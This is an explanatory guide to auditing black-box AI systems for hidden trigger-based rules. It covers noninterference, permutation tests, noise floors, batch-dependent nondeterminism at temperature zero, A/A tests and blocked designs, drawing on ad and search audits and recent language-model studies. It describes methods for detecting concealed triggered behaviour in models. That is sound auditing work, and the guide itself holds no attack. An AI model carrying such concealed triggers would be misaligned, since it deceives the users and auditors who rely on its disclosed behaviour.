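# How to tell random variation from hidden rules in AI systems

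## What random variation and hidden rules look like from outside

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose code and internal state the observer cannot inspect. Most people use AI systems as black boxes. When they send a chatbot the same request twice, they often get different replies. The difference may be chance, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. It may also come from a hidden rule, which is undisclosed logic that changes the outputs when some condition holds. A programmer may have written the rule, or the system may have picked it up in training. The condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a topic, an attribute of the user or a date. Much of the theory on telling chance from rules comes from advertising auditors, security researchers and software testers, who worked on the problem before chatbots were common.

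Suppose that three chatbots each refuse 20% of the requests they receive. Chatbot A draws a random number for every request and refuses when the number falls in the lowest fifth. Chatbot B refuses any request that contains a certain word, and one request in five happens to contain it. Chatbot C runs each account number through a scrambling function (programmers call it a hash) and refuses everything from the fifth of accounts whose scrambled numbers come out lowest. In the operator's monthly statistics the three look identical. A tester who can send requests gets more out of them:

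| | One request, 20 times, one account | Many different requests, one account | One request, many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 4 refusals, scattered | about 20% refused | about 20% refused |
| B | 0 or 20 refusals | refusals wherever the word occurs | all refused or none |
| C | 0 or 20 refusals | all refused or none | about 20% refused, always the same accounts |

Repeating the same request can distinguish A from the others, but only with enough repeats. A answers ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and twenty times in a row about 1.2% of the time (0.8^20). Rewording the request reveals B's rule. Trying fifty accounts once each does not separate A from C, because both refuse about ten of them. Trying the same fifty again does, because C refuses the same ten, while A refuses a new set that includes, on average, two of the original ten. A tester with only one account has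 an 80% chance of never triggering C's rule.

A single pair of outputs is almost useless here. A system might refuse a tester's message containing the word "loan" and answer a colleague's message without it, sent from another account. If "loan" is the trigger, B always produces this split. But A refuses exactly one of two messages 32% of the time, and so does C when the messages come from two accounts. Two matching replies are no more useful, because A produces them the other 68% of the time.

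### Output distributions and temperature

The solution is to compare probabilities instead of individual replies. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a language model as a function that assigns to each input x a probability for every possible output y. These probabilities make up the output distribution for x. When someone asks once, changes the prompt and asks again, each reply is one draw from a distribution, so the two replies can differ even if the distributions are the same. Chatbot A's distribution is 20% refusal and 80% answer for every input. Chatbot B's is 100% refusal if the input contains the word and 0% otherwise. A word that only raised the refusal rate from 20% to 60% would also be a hidden rule, and no individual reply could reveal it.

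In a real language model, randomness enters one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end.

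A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score. Suppose a reply at T = 1 opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, a ratio of four to one. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the ratio to sixteen to one, and "Sorry" drops to about 6%. Raising T to 2 takes the square root of the original ratio, giving two to one, and "Sorry" rises to 33%. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should in principle produce identical replies, though on commercial servers they often do not.

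Because these settings change the probabilities, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) defines a model as a distribution over text given both the prompt and the decoding settings, so two requests with the same words but different temperatures are different inputs. Testers cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature, top-k and top-p among the parameters that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. With such models, the tester has to average over the sampling noise.

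Nobody can write out a full output distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token reply can take 10 to the power of 500 forms. Testers therefore work from samples and reduce each reply to something they can compare, such as whether it is a refusal, how long it is, or how similar its meaning is to another reply's. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which say the same thing in different words. Their method scores similarity of meaning, so it would rightly treat the two as nearly equal. They acknowledge that a test on such scores can miss any difference that doesn't affect meaning.

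### Random relative to what

Chatbots A and C are more alike than they first appear. A's "random" numbers come from a program, and anyone who knew that program's internal state could predict every refusal. C is entirely rule-based, but a tester who opens a new account for each request can't tell it from A, because both refuse one request in five in no discernible order. When the tester uses the same account for every request, C's refusal rate becomes either 0% or 100%.

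"Random" here means random relative to the inputs that the tester can see and set. The output distribution for a given input averages over everything else that affects the reply, including the random-number generator, the server, the time of day and whatever the operator stores about the account. If the tester can then see one of those hidden inputs, part of what looked like noise turns out to follow a rule.

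Text watermarks are a working example. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic marks Claude's output with a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind technique that slightly influences the model's word choices during generation. In the published technique, a secret key and the preceding words determine the direction of each nudge. Anyone with the key can test a passage for the pattern, which otherwise looks like ordinary variation in wording. Anthropic discloses the watermark, so it is not a hidden rule in the sense used here, but it has the same structure and can even depend on a condition. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that several older models may not reliably carry the mark when the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

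### Noninterference

Computer security has had an exact definition of "this input makes no difference" since the early 1980s. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls one group of users on a shared computer noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this on paper, one deletes the first group's commands from a sequence of all users' commands and compares what the second group sees with and without them. The two views must match for every possible sequence. For example, a file might not exist at the start, and some users' ability to create, edit and delete it might be noninterfering with a certain reader. The system will then always report to that reader that there is no such file, whatever the others have done to it.

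Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, applied noninterference to black boxes. They wanted to know how Google used data about visitors to choose advertisements, and they had no access to Google's code. Their version sorts a system's inputs and outputs into H (high, the information under suspicion) and L (low, everything else, including what the tester observes). A system has noninterference from H to L if any two input sequences with the same L part produce outputs with the same L part. For systems that behave randomly, the probabilistic version requires any two such input sequences to produce the same probability distribution over L outputs.

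The definition distinguishes the chatbots when the reply is treated as the L output. If H is the wording of the request, only B has interference. If H is the account number, only C does. A has probabilistic noninterference in both cases, even though its replies change from one call to the next. One reply is not enough to tell whether a system satisfies noninterference, because the condition is a relation between runs.

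The central result of Tschantz and colleagues is that interference is the same thing as a causal effect. They take their notion of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a process as a set of equations, each giving one variable as a (possibly random) function of others. Intervening on a variable X means deleting its equation and setting X to a chosen value. With Z held at some value, X has an effect on Y if two settings of X give Y different probability distributions.

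The proof translates the black box into equations of this kind. Each time step has one equation for the system's state, which depends on the previous state and inputs, and one for each output, which depends on the state. Setting the input variables to a chosen sequence then gives the same distribution of outputs as sending that sequence to the real system. If there is interference, two input sequences with the same L inputs lead to different distributions of L outputs. In the equations, these sequences are two settings of the H variables that give the response different distributions while the L inputs stay fixed, so H has an effect on the response. The same argument in reverse shows that an effect implies interference.

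The theorem made the methods of experimental science available to people auditing software, along with their usual difficulty. A scientist testing whether a drug kills a particular mouse can treat it or leave it untreated, but not both, so she compares groups of mice. An auditor is in much the same position, because every request may change what the system has stored and the auditor can't reset it to try the alternative.

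The system being tested may also include several components, and an outside observer sees only their combined effect. For example, Google might pass a visitor's interest to an advertiser, who then bids differently. The visitor would see different ads even though Google's own selection process ignores the interest. Similarly, when a chatbot sits behind a filter, an experiment can show that a word matters before anyone knows whether the chatbot or the filter reacts to it.

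### Why no black-box test can be certain

Tschantz and colleagues also proved that no black-box analysis can be infallible, whichever answer it gives. Suppose a tester sends chatbot B twenty requests, ten of them with the suspect word, and it refuses exactly those ten. The tester concludes that the word matters. A machine that played back a recording of the same twenty replies in order, whatever anyone sent, would produce identical records and lead the tester to the same conclusion. But the conclusion would be false, because the machine has noninterference, meaning that its outputs do not depend on its inputs. One can build such a playback machine for any system and any finite series of inputs, so every method that ever reports interference can report it wrongly. This is their first theorem, and it holds even for a tester who observes every input and output.

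Their second theorem covers the opposite case, in which a method classifies a system as free of interference after some series of requests. Another system could behave identically on that series but differently on a request the tester never sent. The theorem requires only that the system have at least two possible H inputs and two possible L outputs, since interference could not arise otherwise.

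The playback machine is much less plausible than the machine in the second theorem, and most auditing practice relies on this difference. The playback machine needs a script that happens to fit the tester's sequence. If the tester randomly shuffles the twenty requests, there are 184,756 possible arrangements of ten with the word and ten without, and a script written in advance fits only one of them. The tester can't rule out that coincidence but can calculate exactly how unlikely it is. The machine in the second theorem needs no coincidence, because any system with a trigger outside the tester's sample is an example. Chatbot C is one if the tester has only one account.

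Testers can gather statistical evidence for a hidden rule, and more testing can strengthen it. Evidence that no rule exists does not accumulate in the same way. Tschantz and colleagues left the problem of showing that no rule exists to future work, noting that it would require either examining every way of comparing outputs under every input sequence or having a theory of how the system operates. A more modest goal is to show that any remaining influence is small. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026), which covers the removal of unwanted influences from trained models, treats removal as complete when the remaining causal influence on the output is negligible. It directs a limited number of queries to the pathways where some influence is most likely to remain.

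### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The reasoning behind the shuffled requests appears in Fisher (1956), *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of a text from 1935. It considers a woman who claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, knows that there are four of each kind, and has to sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone without this ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting everything right. Fisher insisted that this chance stays the same even if the cups also differ in strength and temperature in ways that make it certain which four she will pick. A random draw decided which four had the milk first, so her preferences had no bearing on the right answer, and the playback machine fails for the same reason.

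Fisher called the assumption that the woman has no ability the null hypothesis. In an audit, the null hypothesis is that the input under study has no effect on the output distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the woman gets three of the four cups of each kind right, 16 of the 70 possible selections do equally well and one does better, so the p-value is 17/70, or 24%. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. A high p-value does not prove the null hypothesis, because in Fisher's account an experiment can disprove the null hypothesis but never establish it.

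Tschantz and colleagues recommend the permutation test, which generalises the tea calculation to any kind of output. The tester picks a measure of the difference between two groups, computes it with the original group labels, then recomputes it for each possible rearrangement of the labels. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the original, that give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

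A tester sends a chatbot six requests in random order, three with the suspect word and three without. The chatbot refuses all three with the word and answers the others. The difference, measured as refusals with the word minus refusals without it, is 3. If the word has no effect, every way of assigning the labels to these six replies was equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose which three replies get the label "with the word", and only one puts all three refusals under it, so the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. If the chatbot had refused only two of the requests with the word and none of the others, 4 of the 20 labelings would have given a difference at least that large, for a p-value of 20%.

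A three-against-three test cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/20. If a difference in the other direction would have impressed the tester equally, the mirror-image labeling counts too, and the minimum rises to 1/10. Fisher pointed out that anyone who dismisses results as common as one in twenty would be wasting time with three cups of each kind. Tschantz and colleagues found the same problem in a published method for studying Google's ads. The method compared three browser sessions, two alike and one different. They calculated that a permutation test on three units cannot give a p-value below 1/6, however many ads each session collects.

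The permutation test requires very few assumptions. If the tester knew that the chatbot refuses 20% of requests independently of one another, the chance of that perfect split would be 0.2³ × 0.8³, about 0.4%, which is much stronger evidence than 5%. The permutation test doesn't use this information because testers of black boxes seldom have it.

Small tests also have low power. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. For the word that raises refusals from 20% to 60%, three requests with it and three without produce the perfect split only 11% of the time, so even a tester who accepts a p-value of exactly 5% will usually miss the rule. Ten requests of each kind detect it about 42% of the time at the same threshold. Fisher used the tea experiment to show the same gain in what he called sensitiveness. With twelve cups instead of eight, the woman can confuse one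 pair and still reach significance, because the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is 37 in 924.

Reshuffling labels is valid only if they could actually have been assigned that way. Suppose a tester checks whether chatbot C discriminates by country by opening one account in Germany and one in France and sending 100 requests from each. In 32% of such pairs, exactly one account belongs to the fifth that chatbot C refuses, so one account gets 100 refusals and the other gets none. Shuffling the country labels across the 200 replies then gives a tiny p-value, even though country has no effect. The tester assigned countries to two accounts, not to 200 replies, so there are only two possible labelings and the p-value can't be below 1/2.

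Tschantz and colleagues found a milder form of this in real data. They had two browser sessions reload a news page 200 times each, a minute apart. Each session got runs of one kind of ad and then another, as if Google were moving it from one pool of ads to another. In their own tests, they shuffled whole sessions rather than single ads.

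## Measuring how much outputs vary when nothing is changed

Before changing anything, a tester should send the same input many times and record how much the outputs differ. This variation is the noise floor. A difference between two prompts or two users is evidence of a hidden rule only if it exceeds the noise floor.

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent the same request 200 times to each of several commercial models. All the calls fell within three minutes on 1 September 2026, and each opened a new conversation, so no reply could influence the next. The paper records the model name requested, the model name returned and the settings sent, but lists the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers do not disclose them. One model, Perplexity's Sonar, searches the web by default, so its replies could also vary with the search results. Keeping the calls close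 together excludes slow changes, but the resulting noise floor strictly holds only for those three minutes.

Repeating one prompt measures only one kind of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a model's scores into data variance, which comes from differences among the questions, and prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question. A tester who sends fifty different prompts and treats all the spread as noise sets the floor too high. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, analysed how many brands chatbots named in reply to 250 questions. Among repeats of one question, the variance of this count averaged 0.17 to 0.31 times its mean, depending on the model. With all the questions pooled, it was 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company whose product uses this protocol, and withdrew several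 results from the first version because they came from synthetic data. The figures here are the corrected ones.)

The number of repeats needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose c is the variance of the true averages being compared and r is the variance among repeats. With n repeats, the noise in each average has variance r/n, so real differences account for a share c/(c + r/n) of the observed variance. Requiring a share of 80% gives n = 4r/c, a rule Żatuchin recommends applying to a pilot study. For the 250 distinct questions, one or two repeats were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five repeats gave a share of only 27%, which implies that reaching 80% would take about 54 repeats. But the 95% interval for that share ran from 0 to 52%, so the pilot was too imprecise to determine how many repeats were needed.

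### Why temperature zero does not give identical outputs

Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, where nothing should be chosen at random. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reports that ChatGPT wrote different code for the same task at temperature zero, though the code varied less than at the default of 1. The reason was "still controversial" at the time.

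Rounding is part of the reason outputs can vary when nothing is changed. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

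A language model computes its scores by adding up long lists of products, and rounding can make each total depend on the order of addition. But rounding does not explain why that order would change between two identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab found evidence against a common theory, that graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum among many cores and add the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. It explains that the calculations a language model needs to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first.

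The order of addition depends on the size of the batch. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide up the work to suit the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. In a small one, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab showed this effect by multiplying the first row of a 2,048-row matrix on its own and then together with the other rows. The results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows should not affect it.

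Batch size, in turn, depends on how many other people are using the service. The server would produce the same outputs if it received the same set of requests again, but each user controls only one of those requests. Other people's traffic is therefore one of the hidden inputs that an output distribution averages over. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a request batch-invariant when its output is the same, to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch. Batch invariance keeps customers who share a server from affecting each other's outputs, but most servers lack it under their standard settings.

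Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one divergence to the 280th step of a reply, where a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token became the highest-scoring. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply can then change completely. In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 512-token replies to 350 requests, first one request at a time and then under simulated traffic. The two versions of a reply typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, almost no tokens matched at the same position. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that the differences also compound from turn to turn in a conversation.

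Thinking Machines Lab measured the overall effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

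In this experiment, a tester who compared whole texts would find 80 different outputs, while one who checked only whether Feynman was born in New York would find no variation. Xin and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. Changing the load altered the text of 60% of one model's solutions and 37% of the other's, but the final answer in only 2.5% and 1.2%. Qi and colleagues tested requests that require a model to call an outside program, and the call changed in 2 of 188 cases. Reducing each reply to a short answer therefore lowers the noise floor considerably, but it may discard a difference that matters.

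Small samples also miss rare variants, so 20 identical replies are weak evidence that a system is deterministic. A tester who sent the Feynman prompt 20 times would have an 85% chance of never seeing "New York City" at the 103rd token, and one who sent it 200 times would still have a 20% chance of never seeing it.

Outputs can also vary for reasons other than batch size. On one type of GPU, Qi and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly in a batch of one and still got different texts until they switched off a standard component for the model's attention calculations. This is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's account that identical batches give identical results. Commercial services also spread requests over many machines, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that successive requests are likely to reach different GPUs. The paper tracks the log probabilities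 that some services report for each token, which reveal changes in the underlying scores without the added randomness of sampling. For the single-letter prompt "x", GPT-4.1's log probabilities fluctuated throughout a two-week period.

### What identical outputs cost

Operators could remove most of this noise, but doing so slows their servers. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Gond and colleagues found that the slowdown also affected customers who did not need identical outputs. A server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. They proposed generating all text the fast way, recomputing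 it in a fixed order for requests that need deterministic replies, and going back to the last matching token whenever the two versions differ.

By November 2026, making outputs deterministic slowed models down much less than before. Xin and colleagues reported that the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Their system keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which one is used. Qi and colleagues' system took less than half as long as one of those deterministic modes, but its guarantee holds only if the operator also fixes the batch size. With either system, outputs can still change if the model moves to different hardware.

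None of this helps a tester whose operator hasn't adopted it, and the available settings can be misleading. Some models reject a temperature setting, while others accept one that has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which states that setting the temperature causes no error and has no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, also ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who sends "temperature 0" to such a model and gets no error may wrongly conclude that the sampling noise is gone. Some services also accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that replies can still vary with the same seed, even when the service reports the same system configuration. Since neither setting can be relied on to remove the variation, a tester has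 to measure it.

### Noise in search results and advertisements

Website auditors met the same problem earlier, with different causes. The ads on a page change between visits even for the same visitor, which researchers call ad churn. Search results also vary, but less. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, lists the reasons why two identical searches can return different pages. The search engine constantly updates its index of the web, and its data centres hold slightly different copies of that index. It uses the visitor's internet address to guess a location and adds local results. It also runs A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of visitors, often called buckets.

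The previous search can also affect the results. When the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", they got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. A search for "touring" straight after "test" brought up pages about the Turing test. The researchers varied the wait between the two searches to measure how long this effect lasted. When the wait was under ten minutes, the second search shared on average only seven of its ten results with the same search made on its own. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between searches in all their experiments.

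They dealt with the other causes by running each search from all accounts at the same moment, sending all traffic to one data centre and using neighbouring internet addresses. These precautions could not remove every cause of variation. For instance, Google could still put two otherwise identical accounts into different A/B test groups.

### A/A tests

An A/A test measures the remaining noise by comparing two groups that the tester treats identically. Guha, Cheng and Francis used an early form of it in *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (2010) to study how Google selected ads. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Guha's team posed as one user profile twice and as a second profile once. They used the difference between the two identical profiles as a baseline and attributed any difference beyond it to the change of profile. They found that a profile of a gay man received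 far more ads for nursing schools. A person reading the ads could easily have missed this, because nothing about a nursing ad suggests a link to sexual orientation.

The twin design is weak because it yields only one baseline difference. Call the twins A1 and A2 and the other profile B. If the profile has no effect, A2 and B are interchangeable, so about half the time B will differ from A1 more than A2 does. This is the three-session method whose p-value cannot fall below 1/6. Repeating the whole comparison with new sessions remedies this.

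Hannák and colleagues ran A/A comparisons on a larger scale. To test whether gender affected search results, they created four accounts, marked male, female, other and female again, and had each run the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. The two female accounts showed how much results varied when gender was the same. The researchers did the same for age, browser, operating system, search history and other attributes. On both Google and Bing, only being logged in and the user's IP address changed results by more than the noise. Without the duplicate accounts, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation for personalisation based on any of the other attributes.

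They also recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Each time a participant's browser ran a search, two fresh accounts ran it at the same time. The researchers used the term "noise floor" for how often the two fresh accounts' results differed. On Google, a participant's results differed from those of a fresh account 11.7 percentage points more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing the figure was 15.8 points.

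The Google figure is flawed because, for technical reasons, the participants searched over an unencrypted connection and the fresh accounts over an encrypted one. In an A/A test during a week-long pilot, two browsers with encrypted connections returned almost the same sets of results. Their average overlap (the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results on the two pages) was 0.998. The order varied more, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, which for ten results means that about 3 of the 45 possible pairs had swapped places. Between an encrypted and an unencrypted browser, the overlap was 0.95 and the correlation 0.79. Hannák and colleagues' conclusion that noise mattered more than encryption holds for the order, but encryption changed the set of results far more than noise did. Some of the 11.7 points may therefore come from the connection, although unencrypted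 searches also disabled some kinds of personalisation, which would have made the figure too low.

An A/A test also checks the statistical method. If a tester runs the full analysis on many pairs of identical groups, a 5% threshold should produce false alarms in about 5% of them. For example, the flawed country test of chatbot C in the previous section would produce a false alarm for 32% of pairs of German accounts. A tester who tried a single pair would probably see nothing wrong, but one who tried ten would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

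### When the noise has a pattern

Random variation has a predictable size, so variation of a different size can reveal a hidden rule. Suppose ten accounts each send a chatbot the same request 20 times, and it refuses 40 of the 200 calls. If every call has an independent 20% chance of refusal, as with chatbot A, each account should get about 4 refusals, with a variance of 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2. The dispersion statistic is the sum of the squared differences between each account's count and 4, divided by 3.2.

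| Refusals in the ten accounts | Sum of squared differences from 4 | Dispersion statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 30 | 9.4 |
| 12 in two accounts, 2 in each of the others | 160 | 50 |
| 20 in two accounts, 0 in each of the others | 640 | 200 |
| 4 in every account | 0 | 0 |

If the noise is independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of accounts, because the total fixes the last count once the other nine are known. It averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the first row is ordinary noise. Chatbot C produces the third row when two of the ten accounts belong to the fifth of accounts it refuses. A value of 200 is practically impossible by chance, since only 45 of the roughly 2 × 10^42 ways to distribute 40 refusals over 200 calls put them all in two accounts. The second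 row shows that the test also detects a rule that only raises the refusal rate for some accounts.

A very low value is suspicious too. Independent noise would give every account exactly 4 refusals only about once in 290,000 tries, so the last row suggests a quota, such as a rule that refuses every fifth call from each account.

The test needs repeated calls from each account, because with one call per account the statistic always equals the number of accounts. A high value also doesn't identify the cause. If the tester finished all of one account's calls before starting the next, a fault lasting 40 calls could produce the third row without any rule about accounts. Sending the calls in random order across accounts makes this very unlikely. The same calculation works for calls grouped by hour, by wording or by data centre.

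Totals per account can hide a pattern in time. An account with 4 refusals in 20 calls looks normal in the dispersion test, but the 4 refusals might come one after another. They are consecutive in only 17 of the 4,845 ways to place 4 refusals among 20 calls, so the probability of this happening by chance is 0.35%. Such a cluster could mean that the system switched to a stricter mode for a while, as Google seemed to move browser sessions between pools of ads in Tschantz and colleagues' data.

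A common check is to count runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same outcome. Four refusals and 16 answers in random order form 7.4 runs on average, while grouping the refusals in a single block gives only 2 or 3. Counting runs is less useful for finding regular spacing. Refusals at the 3rd, 8th, 13th and 18th calls form 9 runs, the maximum possible, but random order also gives 9 runs 28% of the time. The gaps between refusals are more informative here, since only 5 of the 4,845 possible arrangements have a refusal at exactly every fifth call.

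To detect slower changes, a tester has to compare the first calls with the last. Żatuchin notes that providers can change batching, safety filters or routing without changing the model's version number, and recommends testing whether outputs from separate time windows have the same distribution. Server traffic also varies with the time of day, so even the rounding noise described above may cluster by hour. A tester who measures the noise floor in the morning and compares two prompts in the evening can mistake such a change for an effect of the prompt.

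These p-values are valid only if the tester chose the pattern before seeing the data. Twenty replies contain so many possible patterns that a careful reader will nearly always find an unlikely one. A tester who notices a cluster or a regular gap afterwards should treat it as a guess and test it on a fresh set of calls.

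## Designing a comparison in which only one input differs

Once testers know the noise floor, they can vary one input and check whether the outputs change by more than that. They can attribute the difference to the input only if nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. Tschantz and colleagues point out that in a drug experiment on mice, the scientist may handle the treated mice more, so if those mice die, the handling rather than the drug may have killed them. Careful design rules out such explanations before the experiment starts.

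### Choosing the unit

The unit is whatever the tester assigns to one treatment or the other. In experiments on Google's ads, Tschantz and colleagues used browser instances, each with its own cookies and cache, as units in place of people. Google itself could not be the unit because there is no second Google to compare it with.

Twenty A/A tests, each comparing two identically treated groups of five browsers, showed the effect of analyzing single ads instead of whole browsers. A chi-squared test that counted every ad as a separate unit gave a false alarm in 12 of the 20. Each permutation test that reshuffled whole browsers gave a false alarm in one of the 20.

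With a chatbot, the right unit depends on the suspected trigger. If the trigger is a word in the prompt and each call starts a new conversation, the call can be the unit. If the system may react to something said earlier in a conversation, the unit is the whole session, however many replies it contains. If the trigger is an attribute of the account, the unit is the account, as in the country test of chatbot C.

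### Interchangeable units and random assignment

Units are interchangeable if swapping two of them between the groups, before any treatment, would make no systematic difference to the results. They don't have to be identical. For example, two fresh Firefox browsers on one machine are interchangeable even though they occupy different parts of its memory. Google can detect which browser is being used, so a Firefox browser and an Internet Explorer browser are not interchangeable.

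Random assignment guards against differences that the tester has not noticed. Alternating between treatments can go badly wrong. Suppose an operator sends incoming requests to two servers in turn, and one server has a stricter filter. A tester who alternates between prompts with and without a suspect word sends all the prompts with the word to the same server, and may conclude that the word causes refusals. If the tester shuffles ten prompts of each kind, this split is almost impossible. Smaller imbalances, such as six against four, will still occur, but the permutation test allows for them.

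The order of items inside a prompt needs shuffling too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple tests. But the models favoured the first-listed candidate, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. An auditor who always listed the Black applicant first could have mistaken this preference for racial bias.

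### Running both groups at the same time

Groups run at different times can differ for that reason alone. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score and together moved the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who ran one prompt at the best time and an equally good one at the worst could therefore find a gap of that size.

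Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that operators let quality drop when their servers are busy, but they did not test this, and they studied only one model and one question. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend, and found fairly stable averages, although replies came faster at the weekend. Daily or weekly patterns may not occur in every system, but running the two groups at the same time protects the comparison against them with almost no extra work.

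### Comparing only within blocks

Testers often cannot run all their units at once. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, had the hardware to run only ten browsers at a time, so they used blocking. They ran the browsers in batches of ten, randomly assigned half of each batch to each treatment, and compared browsers only with others in the same batch. Their permutation test reshuffled labels only within each batch.

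A small example shows why this matters. A chatbot writes longer replies at night than by day. A tester sends it six prompts at each time, three with a suspect word and three without, in random order, and counts the words in each reply:

| | Without the suspect word | With the suspect word |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 300, 310, 320 | 330, 340, 350 |
| Day | 100, 110, 120 | 130, 140, 150 |

In both blocks, the three longest replies are the ones to prompts with the word. Each block can be labeled in 20 ways, so the two together can be labeled in 400. Only the actual labeling gives so large a difference in average length, so the p-value is 1/400, or 0.25%. If the tester ignored the blocks and reshuffled all twelve labels together, the time of day would hide this clear effect. Of the 924 possible labelings, 263 would give a difference at least as large, for a p-value of 28%. All but one of those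 263 do so by putting more night replies than day replies in the group with the word, which the tester's design did not allow.

### When units affect one another

Units that use the same system can interfere with one another. Tschantz and colleagues had a browser collect ads, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside seven others. In four versions of the experiment, browsers running alone received 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads, while those running alongside others received 25, 33, 47 and 52. A tester who ran the treated browsers together and the untreated ones one at a time could have mistaken the difference for an effect of the treatment.

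Browsers can affect one another through advertisers' budgets, since money spent showing an ad to one browser is no longer available for another. A permutation test of whether the treatment matters at all is still valid, because if the treatment had no effect on anything, the results would have been the same under any assignment. But interference can distort the size of an effect. Suppose an advertiser can pay for 2,000 showings, and 500 browsers set to male receive 1,600 of them while 500 set to female receive 400. The male browsers average 3.2 showings each. If all 1,000 browsers had been set to male, they would have averaged only 2 each, because the budget would still have covered only 2,000 showings. The experiment shows how the system divided the ads between two competing groups, but it can't be used to predict what either group would see without the other.

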